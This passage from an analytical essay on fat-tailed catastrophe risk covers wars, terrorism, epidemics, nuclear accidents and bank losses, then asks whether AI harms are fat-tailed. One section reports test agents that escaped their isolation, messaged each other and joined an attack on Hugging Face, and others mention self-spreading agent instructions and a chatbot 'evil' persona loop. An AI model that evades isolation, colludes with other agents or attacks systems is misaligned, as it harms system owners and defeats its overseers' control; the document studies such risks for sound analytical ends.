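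New evidence may not bring the two sides together either. Suppose an AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software. One side may conclude that abilities are outpacing control and raise its estimate of the risk, while the other may expect the scare to lead to regulation and lower its estimate. According to the essay, such disagreements can last indefinitely. But the second side has now predicted regulation, and if none follows, that counts against its model.

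### When lesser events carry information

No asteroid large enough to cause human extinction has struck in recorded history, yet according to the essay, the probability of such an impact is well determined. Astronomers can track asteroids and calculate their orbits, which gives direct evidence about the chance of a collision. The probability of an unprecedented event therefore need not depend mainly on the prior.

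Where no such measurements exist, the essay recommends that the two sides agree in advance on an observable event that must come before the catastrophe (a precursor) and on how seeing it would change their estimates. Examples include sustained human-to-human transmission before a pandemic and an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose the precursor has a 20% chance each year under the dangerous model and a 2% chance under the safe model. If both models start with a weight of one half, ten years without the precursor would reduce the weight on the dangerous model to 12%, compared with 47.5% after ten years without a catastrophe in the earlier example. Seeing the precursor in the first year would raise that weight to 91%.

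If the catastrophe cannot happen without the precursor, the precursor's frequency is also an upper limit on the catastrophe's. How often the precursor leads to catastrophe has to be estimated separately, and if it never has, that estimate may again depend on the prior.

Small accidents, wars and outbreaks can provide the same kind of evidence if both models connect them to the large ones. Fifty observations were enough to tell α = 1 from α = 2 because each of those tails follows a single law at every size. They were not enough to tell the plain tail from the kinked one, because the kinked tail does not follow a single law. How much we can learn about a catastrophe from smaller events therefore depends on whether the same law governs both.

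## Do the largest events follow the same law as the smaller ones?

Researchers have fitted tail distributions to records of terrorist attacks, wars, epidemics, nuclear accidents and bank losses. In several of these records, the largest events are consistent with a power law that also fits the smaller ones. They are usually also consistent with a thinner tail, which gives much lower probabilities for events larger than any recorded.

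### Testing a power law against its rivals

The most widely used test for a power law comes from Clauset and colleagues. The analyst chooses a threshold and estimates the tail exponent above it. To check whether a power law is plausible, the analyst then measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted exceedance probabilities. Next, the analyst draws about 2,500 artificial samples from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures the largest gap between each sample and its own fit. The p-value is the share of artificial samples with a larger gap than the real data. If it is 0.1 or less, the analyst rejects the power law.

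A high p-value doesn't establish a power law, because another distribution may fit just as well. The analyst also compares how probable the data are under the power law and under an alternative such as the lognormal, and prefers one only if the difference is too large to be due to chance. In simulations, this rule led to the wrong choice only a few times in a thousand, even with modest samples, but it often led to no choice at all.

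Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets, and a power law was plausible for 17 of them. The power law failed the test for earthquakes in California, which a power law cut off at large sizes described much better. The comparison ruled out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of files sent over the web, which a power law did not fit either. The table gives the results for wars and terrorist attacks, with the exponents converted to tail exponents.

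| | Wars, 1816–1980 | Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of size | Battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations | Deaths |
| Events | 115 | 9,101 |
| Events above the threshold | 70 | 547 |
| Tail exponent | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 1.4 ± 0.2 |
| p-value of the power law | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| p-value of the comparison with a lognormal | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The lognormal fits both the wars and the attacks slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. This is unsurprising with 70 wars, but even 547 attacks were too few to show which distribution fits better.

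### The chance of an attack as large as 9/11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) tested whether 9/11 was an outlier in a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The next deadliest attack in the database, a 2007 truck bombing in the Iraqi town of Sinjar, killed about 500. Clauset and Woodard removed 9/11 from the data and calculated how likely such a record was to contain at least one attack of that size.

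A rough calculation starts with the 994 attacks in the record that killed at least 10 people. The tail exponent above that threshold is 1.4, so each of these attacks had a chance of (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or 1 in 2,600, of being at least as deadly as 9/11. The chance that at least one of the 994 would be that deadly is 32%.

In the full version, Clauset and Woodard repeated the estimate on 10,000 bootstrap samples, each made by drawing attacks at random from the real record, with repeats allowed. The spread of the results reflects the uncertainty about the tail.

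| Assumed tail | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

The stretched exponential has a thinner tail than any power law but a fatter one than an exponential. All four estimates are far above Clauset and Woodard's 1% threshold for an outlier, so 9/11 is consistent with the law that describes smaller attacks. But the highest estimate is three times the lowest, even though 9/11 was only five or six times as deadly as the next deadliest attack, and the gap would widen for larger attacks.

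The results also depend on which attacks the record includes. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gives a 53% chance, with an interval of 12–85%. For attacks in economically developed countries, the estimate is 3% if the threshold is estimated from the data and 22% if it is fixed at 10 deaths. In those countries the tail falls more slowly above 10 deaths than below, so including the smaller attacks in the fit makes large ones look less likely than they are.

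The expected loss is even more sensitive to the exponent α than the chance of a 9/11-sized attack is. With α = 1.4, attacks that kill at least 10 people kill 35 on average. Before 1998 the database mainly covered international attacks, and α for those years is about 0.92, which implies an infinite mean. Yet the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack is 48% using only those years, not much above the 35% from the full record.

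The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, ran the same program on simulated records of 1,000 attacks, for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six tests, the 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time. One failure occurred because the program set the threshold too low, which made the estimated tail too fat.

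The chance of another very large attack depends as much on how often attacks occur as on the shape of the tail. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least 10 people stayed near 8%. Using different models of the tail, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of another 9/11-sized attack in 2012 to 2021 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000.

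All these figures treat attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned this assumption when the journal invited comments. Later data give it some support. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, found similar power-law patterns in conflicts from 1989 to 2016 and in the attacks of individual terrorist organizations. But even if ordinary attacks follow a stable pattern, an attack with a biological or nuclear weapon might not fit it.

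### How long peace must last to show that war has changed

Few wars have broken out between major powers since 1945, and scholars disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a real change. In the 1940s, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars break out at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law. If both are still true, long quiet periods will occur by chance.

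*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes a test, first published in 2018, of this model on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the test does not reject a power law (p = 0.78), and the estimated tail exponent is 0.53 ± 0.07. The 95% interval for the exponent, about 0.39 to 0.67, is entirely in the range where the mean is infinite. The chance that a given war of this size is at least as deadly as the Second World War is 1 in 21 at the lower end of the interval and 1 in 180 at the upper end. Clauset's simulations, which allow for this uncertainty, give a 43% chance of at least one such war in 100 years.

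To test the long peace, Clauset counted "large" wars, those in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 alone | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated histories in which wars broke out in the same years as the real ones but had sizes drawn at random from the whole record. In 62% of these histories, some period of 64 years had five or fewer large wars, so the long peace is unremarkable if the underlying pattern of war has not changed. If large wars kept breaking out only once every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 more years before 95% of simulated histories were more violent than the real one. With no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), the University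 of Colorado Boulder's summary of the paper, gives a range of 100 to 140 years.

This result is weaker evidence for a constant rate than it may seem. The 62% figure counts quiet periods anywhere in the 181 years, not only after 1939. If the 24 large wars had been spread randomly over the whole period, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 years would be about 10%. At the earlier rate, we would expect about ten large wars in those years, and at half that rate about five, which is how many occurred. The data are therefore consistent both with no change and with a halving of the risk. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed, but argues that the change cannot have been dramatic.

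Other methods find a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that place one around 1950 or 1965, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as further candidates. The result depends heavily on how one measures a war's size. Dividing deaths by the world's population nearly always makes wars appear to decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset uses absolute numbers because there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population.

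Records of the deadliest conflicts are even less useful for detecting a trend. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths occurred an average of 93 years apart over the past two millennia, with a mean absolute deviation of 114 years. Sixty years without such a conflict is therefore weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

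### A mean that takes the population limit into account

A tail exponent of 0.53 implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb developed a method that respects this limit. They applied it to 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and scaled the death tolls to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. The method has three steps:

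1. Transform each death toll Y into Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)), where L is the threshold and H the world population. This hardly changes tolls far below H but stretches those near H toward infinity. A toll of 10 million becomes 10.007 million, while 3.6 billion becomes 5 billion and 7.1 billion becomes 31 billion.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the transformed tolls, which have no upper limit.
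3. Convert the fitted distribution back to actual deaths and calculate its mean.

With a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the estimated shape parameter ξ is 1.59 (standard error 0.13), which gives a tail exponent of 0.63 (95% interval about 0.54 to 0.74). The mean of the transformed tolls is therefore infinite, but the mean is finite once they are converted back to actual tolls. Cirillo and Taleb call this finite mean the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the sample.

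| Threshold | Sample mean | Shadow mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12.8 million | 36.8 million | 2.9 |
| 145,000 | 17.7 million | 36.9 million | 2.1 |
| 500,000 | 28.8 million | 56.5 million | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.5 million | 65.5 million | 1.7 |

(The paper gives the last ratio as 1.85, but this does not match its own means.)

The estimate of ξ is robust to many errors in the historical record. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, the estimate stayed above 1 in more than 99% of 100,000 trials. The estimate also hardly changed when they replaced each death toll with a random value between historians' lowest and highest estimates.

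The shadow mean is much less certain. With the published ξ and scale, the paper's formula gives about 30 million for the threshold of 145,000, not 36.9 million. Varying ξ across its 95% interval while keeping the scale fixed gives a range of about 15 to 54 million. The sample mean of 17.7 million lies within that range, so the data do not firmly establish that the true mean is higher, although with so fat a tail it probably is.

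The method also assumes that the same law holds almost all the way to the extinction of humanity. The deadliest conflict in the record relative to population, China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19% of the people alive at the time. The cap makes the shadow mean finite, but about 60% of that mean comes from conflicts that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record.

### Epidemics and the lognormal alternative

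In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) used the same method on the 72 epidemics that Ioannidis and Taleb later debated. They concluded that the death tolls are extremely fat-tailed, but that the risk is finite once one accounts for population size.

*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) fitted a lognormal distribution to the same 72 death tolls. The lognormal, with σ = 3.58, fits the whole record, from 1,000 deaths upward (p = 0.95). A power law fits only above about 33,000 deaths, with a tail exponent of 0.344 (p = 0.21). The table extends both fits, assuming that about 60% of the epidemics exceed 33,000 deaths, as the lognormal implies.

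| Death toll above | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 million | 1 in 64 | 1 in 26 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 400 | 1 in 58 |

Among 72 epidemics, we would expect about one to cause more than 100 million deaths under the lognormal and about three under the power law. Chance can easily account for a difference that small.

Corral also showed that two of the diagnostics Cirillo and Taleb relied on cannot tell the two distributions apart. One is a plot of the average excess over a threshold, which also rises for a lognormal. The other is the largest death toll as a share of the total. If the mean is finite, this share eventually shrinks to zero, but for a lognormal with such a large σ it shrinks very slowly. In a fuller reanalysis, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), Corral concluded that a power law is possible but that other distributions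 explain the data equally well.

Replacing the power law with a lognormal does not make the expected loss easier to estimate. The fitted lognormal has a finite mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, but more than half of that mean comes from death tolls above 8 billion, roughly the world's population. An analyst therefore has to cap the death toll with either distribution.

Knowing how epidemics spread doesn't settle the choice either. Taleb and colleagues point out that infections multiply, so the death toll is roughly e^r, where r is the growth rate times how long the growth lasts. The death toll then follows a power law if r is exponentially distributed, but a lognormal distribution if r is normally distributed. They also argue that past epidemics may understate the present danger because global travel lets a disease reach everyone.

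The largest epidemics may be smaller than a power law predicts. In a comment on the essay *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a reader reports that a power law with a cutoff fits epidemic data well, while an ordinary power law predicts more pandemics on the scale of 1918 or COVID-19 than the record contains. The cutoff makes the most extreme death tolls much less likely.

### From past wars to human extinction

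If a tail becomes steeper among the largest events, the estimated probability of an even larger one depends on how many of them the fit includes. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* shows how large this effect can be. It uses the share of the world's population that died in conflicts in each of the 601 years from 1400 to 2000, which was about 1% at its highest. It fits Pareto tails to the deadliest years and extends them to extinction, a share about 100 times as large as the highest in the data.

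| Years used in the fit | Yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Deadliest 48% (about 287 years) | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Years with deaths above about 0.1% of the population (132 years) | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Deadliest 32 years | 1 in 110 billion |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of about 14 million, although they come from the same data and the same type of distribution. Their tail exponents are roughly 1 and 4. The essay also fits 111 types of distribution to the deadliest tenth of the years. Across these fits, the median annual probability of extinction is zero, but the 95th percentile is about 5%. At 5% a year, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

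The essay's preferred estimate is the lowest of the three, on the grounds that the deadliest years should be the most informative about extinction. This would be reasonable if the 32 years were independent events, but a long war contributes many of them. In the essay's data, the deadliest years fall in the first half of the 17th century, mainly because of the Thirty Years' War. That ranking depends on a correction for missing records, which assumes that historians have recorded only 4% of conflict deaths in 1400 and 10% in 1700. Without the correction, the deadliest years are those of the two world wars.

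Dividing wars into years can also make the tail look thinner than it is. A war that kills 5% of humanity over ten years appears as ten years of 0.5%, none of which is extreme. The essay explains the steepening by noting that deaths cannot exceed the population, but the steepening begins at about 0.1%, far below that limit. Cirillo and Taleb counted whole conflicts and found an exponent near 0.6. Whether deaths are counted by year or by war can therefore matter as much as the choice of distribution.

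### Dragon kings and nuclear accidents

The largest events can also be bigger than we would predict from the smaller ones. The physicist Didier Sornette calls an extreme event a "dragon king" if it arises from a different mechanism than the smaller events. In a nuclear plant, for example, safety systems contain most faults, but once a reactor core melts and radiation escapes, the damage can grow out of control. A tail fitted to contained faults would underestimate the chance of a disaster and the expected loss.

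*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) studies 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. It estimates that the costs of accidents after Three Mile Island in 1979 follow a Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.55, and that the largest disasters cost even more than this tail implies. It also estimates a 50% chance that another accident at least as costly as the 2011 Fukushima disaster will occur within 50 years.

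*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) puts the expected cost of Fukushima at $170 billion, about 60% of the damage from all recorded accidents. In a pure Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.4, the largest event would account for that share on average. The paper finds outliers in both damage and radiation released, and because the two measures are related, it concludes that the largest accidents are dragon kings.

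Fukushima's size alone does not show that the largest events follow a different law. Under a Pareto tail with α below 1, the largest event in a large sample makes up on average a fraction 1 − α of the total. With α = 0.55 that average is 45%, and the share varies so much between samples that 60% would not be unusual.

It is generally hard to show that an event is an outlier when the tail is fat. If all events follow the same Pareto law, the largest is at least r times the size of the second largest with probability r^(−α). The 9/11 attack was about 5.5 times as deadly as the next deadliest, and a ratio at least that large occurs by chance about 9% of the time when α = 1.4. For that chance to be only 5%, the ratio must be about 8.5. With a tail as fat as that of nuclear accidents (α = 0.55), it must be about 230, so this test would detect a dragon king only if it were enormous.

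Several dragon kings are not necessarily easier to detect than one. If two disasters are similarly large, the gap between them is small, and a test of only the largest event misses both. Analysts can test groups of events instead, but if they choose the group after seeing the data, they will find outliers too easily. Larger samples make detection easier. In Clauset and Woodard's simulations, a few hundred ordinary events were enough to recognize an added outlier with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, but those simulations included only one outlier.

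The case for dragon kings is therefore strongest where engineers can identify a separate mechanism behind the largest events. A core melt is one such mechanism, and engineers can study its frequency directly. If the only evidence is that the largest event looks too big for the law that fits the smaller ones, a fatter tail explains it just as well.

### Operational losses at banks

Banks have used these methods to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses, which are caused by fraud, lawsuits, system failures and human error. Rules published in 2004 by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, allowed large banks to use their own models for this. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability, falling short in only one year in 1,000 on average. Banks needed at least five years of their own loss data, or three when they first adopted the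 approach, and supplemented it with other banks' losses and experts' scenarios.

Suppose a bank has recorded 100 losses above €1 million in five years, or 20 a year, and the losses follow a Pareto law exactly. If the estimated exponent is 1, its standard error is 0.1, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. To meet the 99.9% standard, the bank must estimate the loss size that only one in 20,000 losses exceeds.

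| Tail exponent | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | €3.8 billion |
| 1.0 | €20 billion |
| 0.8 | €240 billion |

With an exponent of 1, the largest of the 100 recorded losses would typically be around €100 million. The central estimate is about 200 times that, and the highest figure exceeds the capital of any bank in Europe.

Exponents this low did appear in practice. In 2004, Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy fitted generalized Pareto distributions to losses that 89 banks had reported to the Committee. In six of eight lines of business, the estimated mean was infinite. The required capital is still finite in such a model, because it depends on an exceedance probability and not on the expected loss. But spreading risk appears to increase it. If α = 0.8, two identical and independent departments need about 19% more capital together than separately.

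In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the approach. It cited the models' complexity and the difficulty of comparing banks that modeled their losses differently, not infinite means as such. The final rules of December 2017 replaced the models with a standard formula based on a bank's income and its average yearly losses over ten years. This average is also unreliable when the tail is fat, but the formula limits its effect on required capital, and national regulators may exclude past losses.

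## Do harms from AI have fat tails?

Unlike wars and bank losses, harms from AI have hardly any records that give their size in deaths or dollars. No existing data set is good enough to estimate a tail exponent for them, so anyone who models AI catastrophes has to assume the tail's shape. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes a way to estimate catastrophic losses from advanced AI, uses a thin-tailed exponential distribution in its simplest case. Several mechanisms could produce a much fatter tail, and losses from cyberattacks, the most similar harm with usable loss data, do seem to be fat-tailed.

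### Shared models, copying and chosen targets

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model can reach thousands of customers at once. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the total averages $10 million, and the chance that it exceeds $30 million is below 1 in 10 million. If all the firms use one model and fail together, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

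Sharing a model makes a very large loss far more likely, but it does not create a fat tail by itself, because the loss in this example cannot exceed $1 billion. Losses would follow a power law if the number of users per model or tool did. Trout and colleagues point out two safeguards, which are that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider.

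A harm that multiplies until somebody stops it can produce a true power law, for the same reason that an epidemic can:

1. The harm starts at size 1 and grows at rate g, so it reaches e^(gt) after time t.
2. People stop it at a constant rate h, so the chance that it is still growing at time t is e^(−ht).
3. The harm exceeds x only if it is still growing at time ln(x)/g. Therefore P(X > x) = e^(−h · ln(x)/g) = x^(−h/g).

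The tail exponent α is h/g, the rate of containment divided by the rate of growth. If the harm doubles every day and takes one day to stop on average, α is 1.44, and the chance that the harm grows more than a thousandfold is 1 in 21,000. If it takes two days to stop on average, α is 0.72, that chance is about 1 in 150, and the mean harm is infinite.

AI could speed up the growth. Copying an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) takes little beyond the computing power to run it, and agents can pass harmful instructions to one another. Researchers have built such self-spreading instructions, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has persisted or caused a major loss. They describe a small, accidental feedback loop in 2023. Users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot's searches then turned up those posts, which made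 the persona easier to bring out.

Attackers also look for valuable targets. An attacker who can hit the most valuable of 1,000 targets is almost 1,000 times as likely to cause a very large loss as one who picks a target at random, but the tail exponent stays the same. The effect depends on how unequal the targets' values are. The most valuable of 1,000 is worth about 7.5 times the average if values follow an exponential distribution, and typically more than 40 times the average if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. Choosing targets makes an existing fat tail more dangerous but cannot turn a thin tail into a fat one. However, owners tend to defend valuable targets better.

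### Random movement near a critical point

Sudden jumps are another possible source of fat tails. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes an AI system by a single number, such as how far its behavior has drifted from what its developers intended. A control parameter c, which could stand for computing power or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. While c is below a critical value c\*, the system stays close to its safe state and causes no loss. When c rises above c\*, the system jumps to a distant state and causes a loss that depends on the size of the jump.

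Whether the losses have a fat tail depends on how the jump varies with c. There are two possibilities, and in both, a positive number q describes how strongly the loss responds.

| | Jump is largest right at c\* | Jump grows beyond c\* |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | proportional to (c − c\*)^(−q) | proportional to (c − c\*)^q |
| When losses are huge | c is barely above c\* | c is far above c\* |
| Tail exponent of the loss | 1/q, even if c has a thin tail | the tail exponent of c, divided by q |

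Suppose that c follows a standard normal distribution, c\* is 2 and q is 1. If the jump is largest at the critical point, the chance of a loss above 10 is about 1 in 200, and that of a loss above 1,000 is about 1 in 19,000. The loss then has a power-law tail with α = 1, although c itself has a thin tail. If the jump instead grows as c moves past the critical point, a loss above 10 requires c to exceed 12, which has a probability below 1 in 10^32.

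In the first case, the fat tail comes from assuming that damage is unlimited at the critical point and decreases beyond it. It is hard to think of an AI accident that would behave this way. In the second case, the loss has a fat tail only if c already has one. Perrier's equations mix the two cases. The main theorem assumes that the jump is unlimited at c\*, but then treats a loss as large when c lies beyond a certain point, which is true only if the jump grows with the distance past c\*. In Perrier's worked example, the jump grows with the square root of that distance, so the example belongs to the second case. The paper describes conditions under which AI harms would have fat tails, but it contains no data to show that those conditions hold.

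If AI systems do have critical points of this kind, accidents below them may provide no information about what happens above them, and the largest harms would then be dragon kings.

### Barriers, detection and repair

The opposing view is that people and institutions stop most harms before they become very large. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the broadest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations and laws change slowly and regulators watch the riskiest uses most closely. Society would have time to learn from small accidents.

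Anesthesia is an example of such learning. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, after doctors and insurers began studying past malpractice claims together. Claims also became less severe, with the share involving death or permanent brain damage falling from 56% to 32% over the same period. But anesthesia changed slowly, whereas Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. Lessons from old accidents may therefore not apply to the newest systems.

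In the growth model above, the tail depends on how people respond. If they always stop the harm within a fixed time T, it cannot exceed e^(gT), and the tail ends there. If containment becomes steadily more likely the longer the harm lasts, the tail falls faster than any power law, much like a lognormal tail. The tail follows a power law only if the rate of containment stays constant, even for harms that are already enormous and that everybody has noticed.

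Real responses do tend to grow with the damage. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) recounts that during the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, companies that had heard about the first victims switched off their own computers. Cryptocurrency thefts provide more systematic evidence, because many of the attacked systems have emergency controls that can freeze funds. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) identifies 601 thefts in which such controls could have helped. They were used in only 130 of these thefts, but those 130 account for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion at stake.

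The controls often fail to save the money when they are used. In 52 cases that Elem and Talmon checked in detail, small groups of keyholders typically acted within about 30 minutes, but their containment success was only 38%. In one theft in November 2025, a blockchain operator froze the suspected attacker's accounts within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds were lost because the attacker had found a way to move them from a different account. In a related attack on the exchange Balancer, some pools of funds had an emergency stop that expired after a set period. The attack succeeded in pools where the stop had expired, but the team paused newer pools and contained the loss there.

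### The attacks of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Copying and spreading between systems are therefore real possibilities. But the number of agents in the test limited how many could join, and one event is not enough to estimate how often such an attack would grow ten or a hundred times larger.

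Attacks by people using AI became much more common in the fall. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise from September on (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). The rate rose roughly eightfold, and many of the break-ins are thought to involve AI.

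If the new attacks have the same size distribution as the old ones, an eightfold increase in frequency makes attacks above any given size eight times as common and leaves α unchanged. But the new attacks may well be smaller on average. The British agency described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Cheap attacks on poorly defended targets could multiply the number of incidents without adding many large ones.

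The discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, tested whether rapid repair can limit the harm from a shared weakness. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open on purpose, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). This near miss could mean that quick repair keeps the tail thin, but it is equally consistent with a fat tail and some luck.

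### Why severity scores cannot give a tail exponent

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, is the obvious source of data on the distribution of AI harms. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes an export of the Tracker from June 2026. The export contains 1,498 incidents rated in ten categories, such as physical injury and financial loss, with positive ratings from 1 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and 10 are rated 5.

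These ratings are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The Hill estimator uses the ratios between sizes, so it would not give meaningful results for these ratings. The scale also ends at 5, so it does not distinguish among the largest harms.

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to each of 21 language models and had other models grade the errors from 0 to 4, with invented information at the top. Wang then applied a formula from earthquake research, in which the number of errors at or above a given score falls by a factor of 10^b with every extra point. For DeepSeek-V3.2, b is 0.655. Converting b into a tail exponent for harm requires deciding how much more harm an extra point represents.

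| Harm from one extra point | Tail exponent of harm |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 2.2 |
| 10 times as much | 0.66 |
| 100 times as much | 0.33 |

The same scores therefore imply either a finite variance or an infinite mean, depending on a choice that cannot be settled from the data. Wang accepts that a scale with a maximum cannot support claims about the true tail. Even within the scale, a pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21 models.

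Knowing the dollar boundaries between the ratings would help, because one could then estimate an exponent from the number of losses in each band. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published boundaries for a related scale used in its survey of experts, where level 3 runs from $1 million to $100 million, level 4 from $100 million to $10 billion, and level 5 starts at $100 billion. The export cannot be using these boundaries, because ten AI incidents would then each have cost at least $100 billion. Even with the right boundaries, such wide bands would make the tail hard to estimate, because few losses would fall in the higher ones. If α were 1, only one in 100 losses above $1 million would exceed $100 million.

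The severity ratings are also uncertain. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents may be rated one or two points higher or lower than a human would rate them. Only ten incidents have the top rating, so a few wrong ratings would noticeably change that count.

Giudici and colleagues measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the five levels, which avoids treating the ratings as amounts. Environmental harm is the most concentrated category because nearly all incidents have the lowest environmental rating, so its concentration doesn't indicate a fat tail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only one incident with a higher rating for direct environmental damage.

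### Which incidents get reported

Replacing the scores with dollar amounts would not correct the bias in which incidents the database includes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies. The study had no data on what the incidents cost. Trout and colleagues add that companies settle many lawsuits out of court, so some large losses are not made public.

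These gaps affect the estimated tail exponent if the chance of being reported depends on an incident's size. Dramatic events attract journalists, which makes the tail look fatter in the record than it is, as with historical epidemics. Secret settlements hide some large claims, which makes it look thinner. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

How often AI causes harm is also hard to infer from the number of reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that the number of reported incidents depends on how often people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which described two cases, and 12 entries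 for 2025, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of the 2025 cases came from a few entries that summarized many cases at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Much of the apparent increase may therefore reflect what companies chose to publish.

The same problem affects the 487 cases in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents. Companies that publish more about their failures appear more often, and successful safeguards rarely get reported. For 390 of the cases, the sources do not mention whether any safeguard worked. The registry therefore warns against using its counts to estimate how often incidents happen.

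Researchers can correct for some of the problems with incident data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adjusts for the delay between an incident and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from surges of public attention. These corrections improve estimates of how often incidents happen, but they can't fill in missing data on how large the harms were.

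### What cyber losses suggest

Because there is so little data on AI harms, researchers have to use data from related risks. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that no loss data exist for estimating how strongly extreme AI losses move together, and recommends using data on cloud outages and attacks on widely used software instead. Cyber losses share several of the mechanisms described above, including shared components, self-spreading attacks and deliberate targeting.

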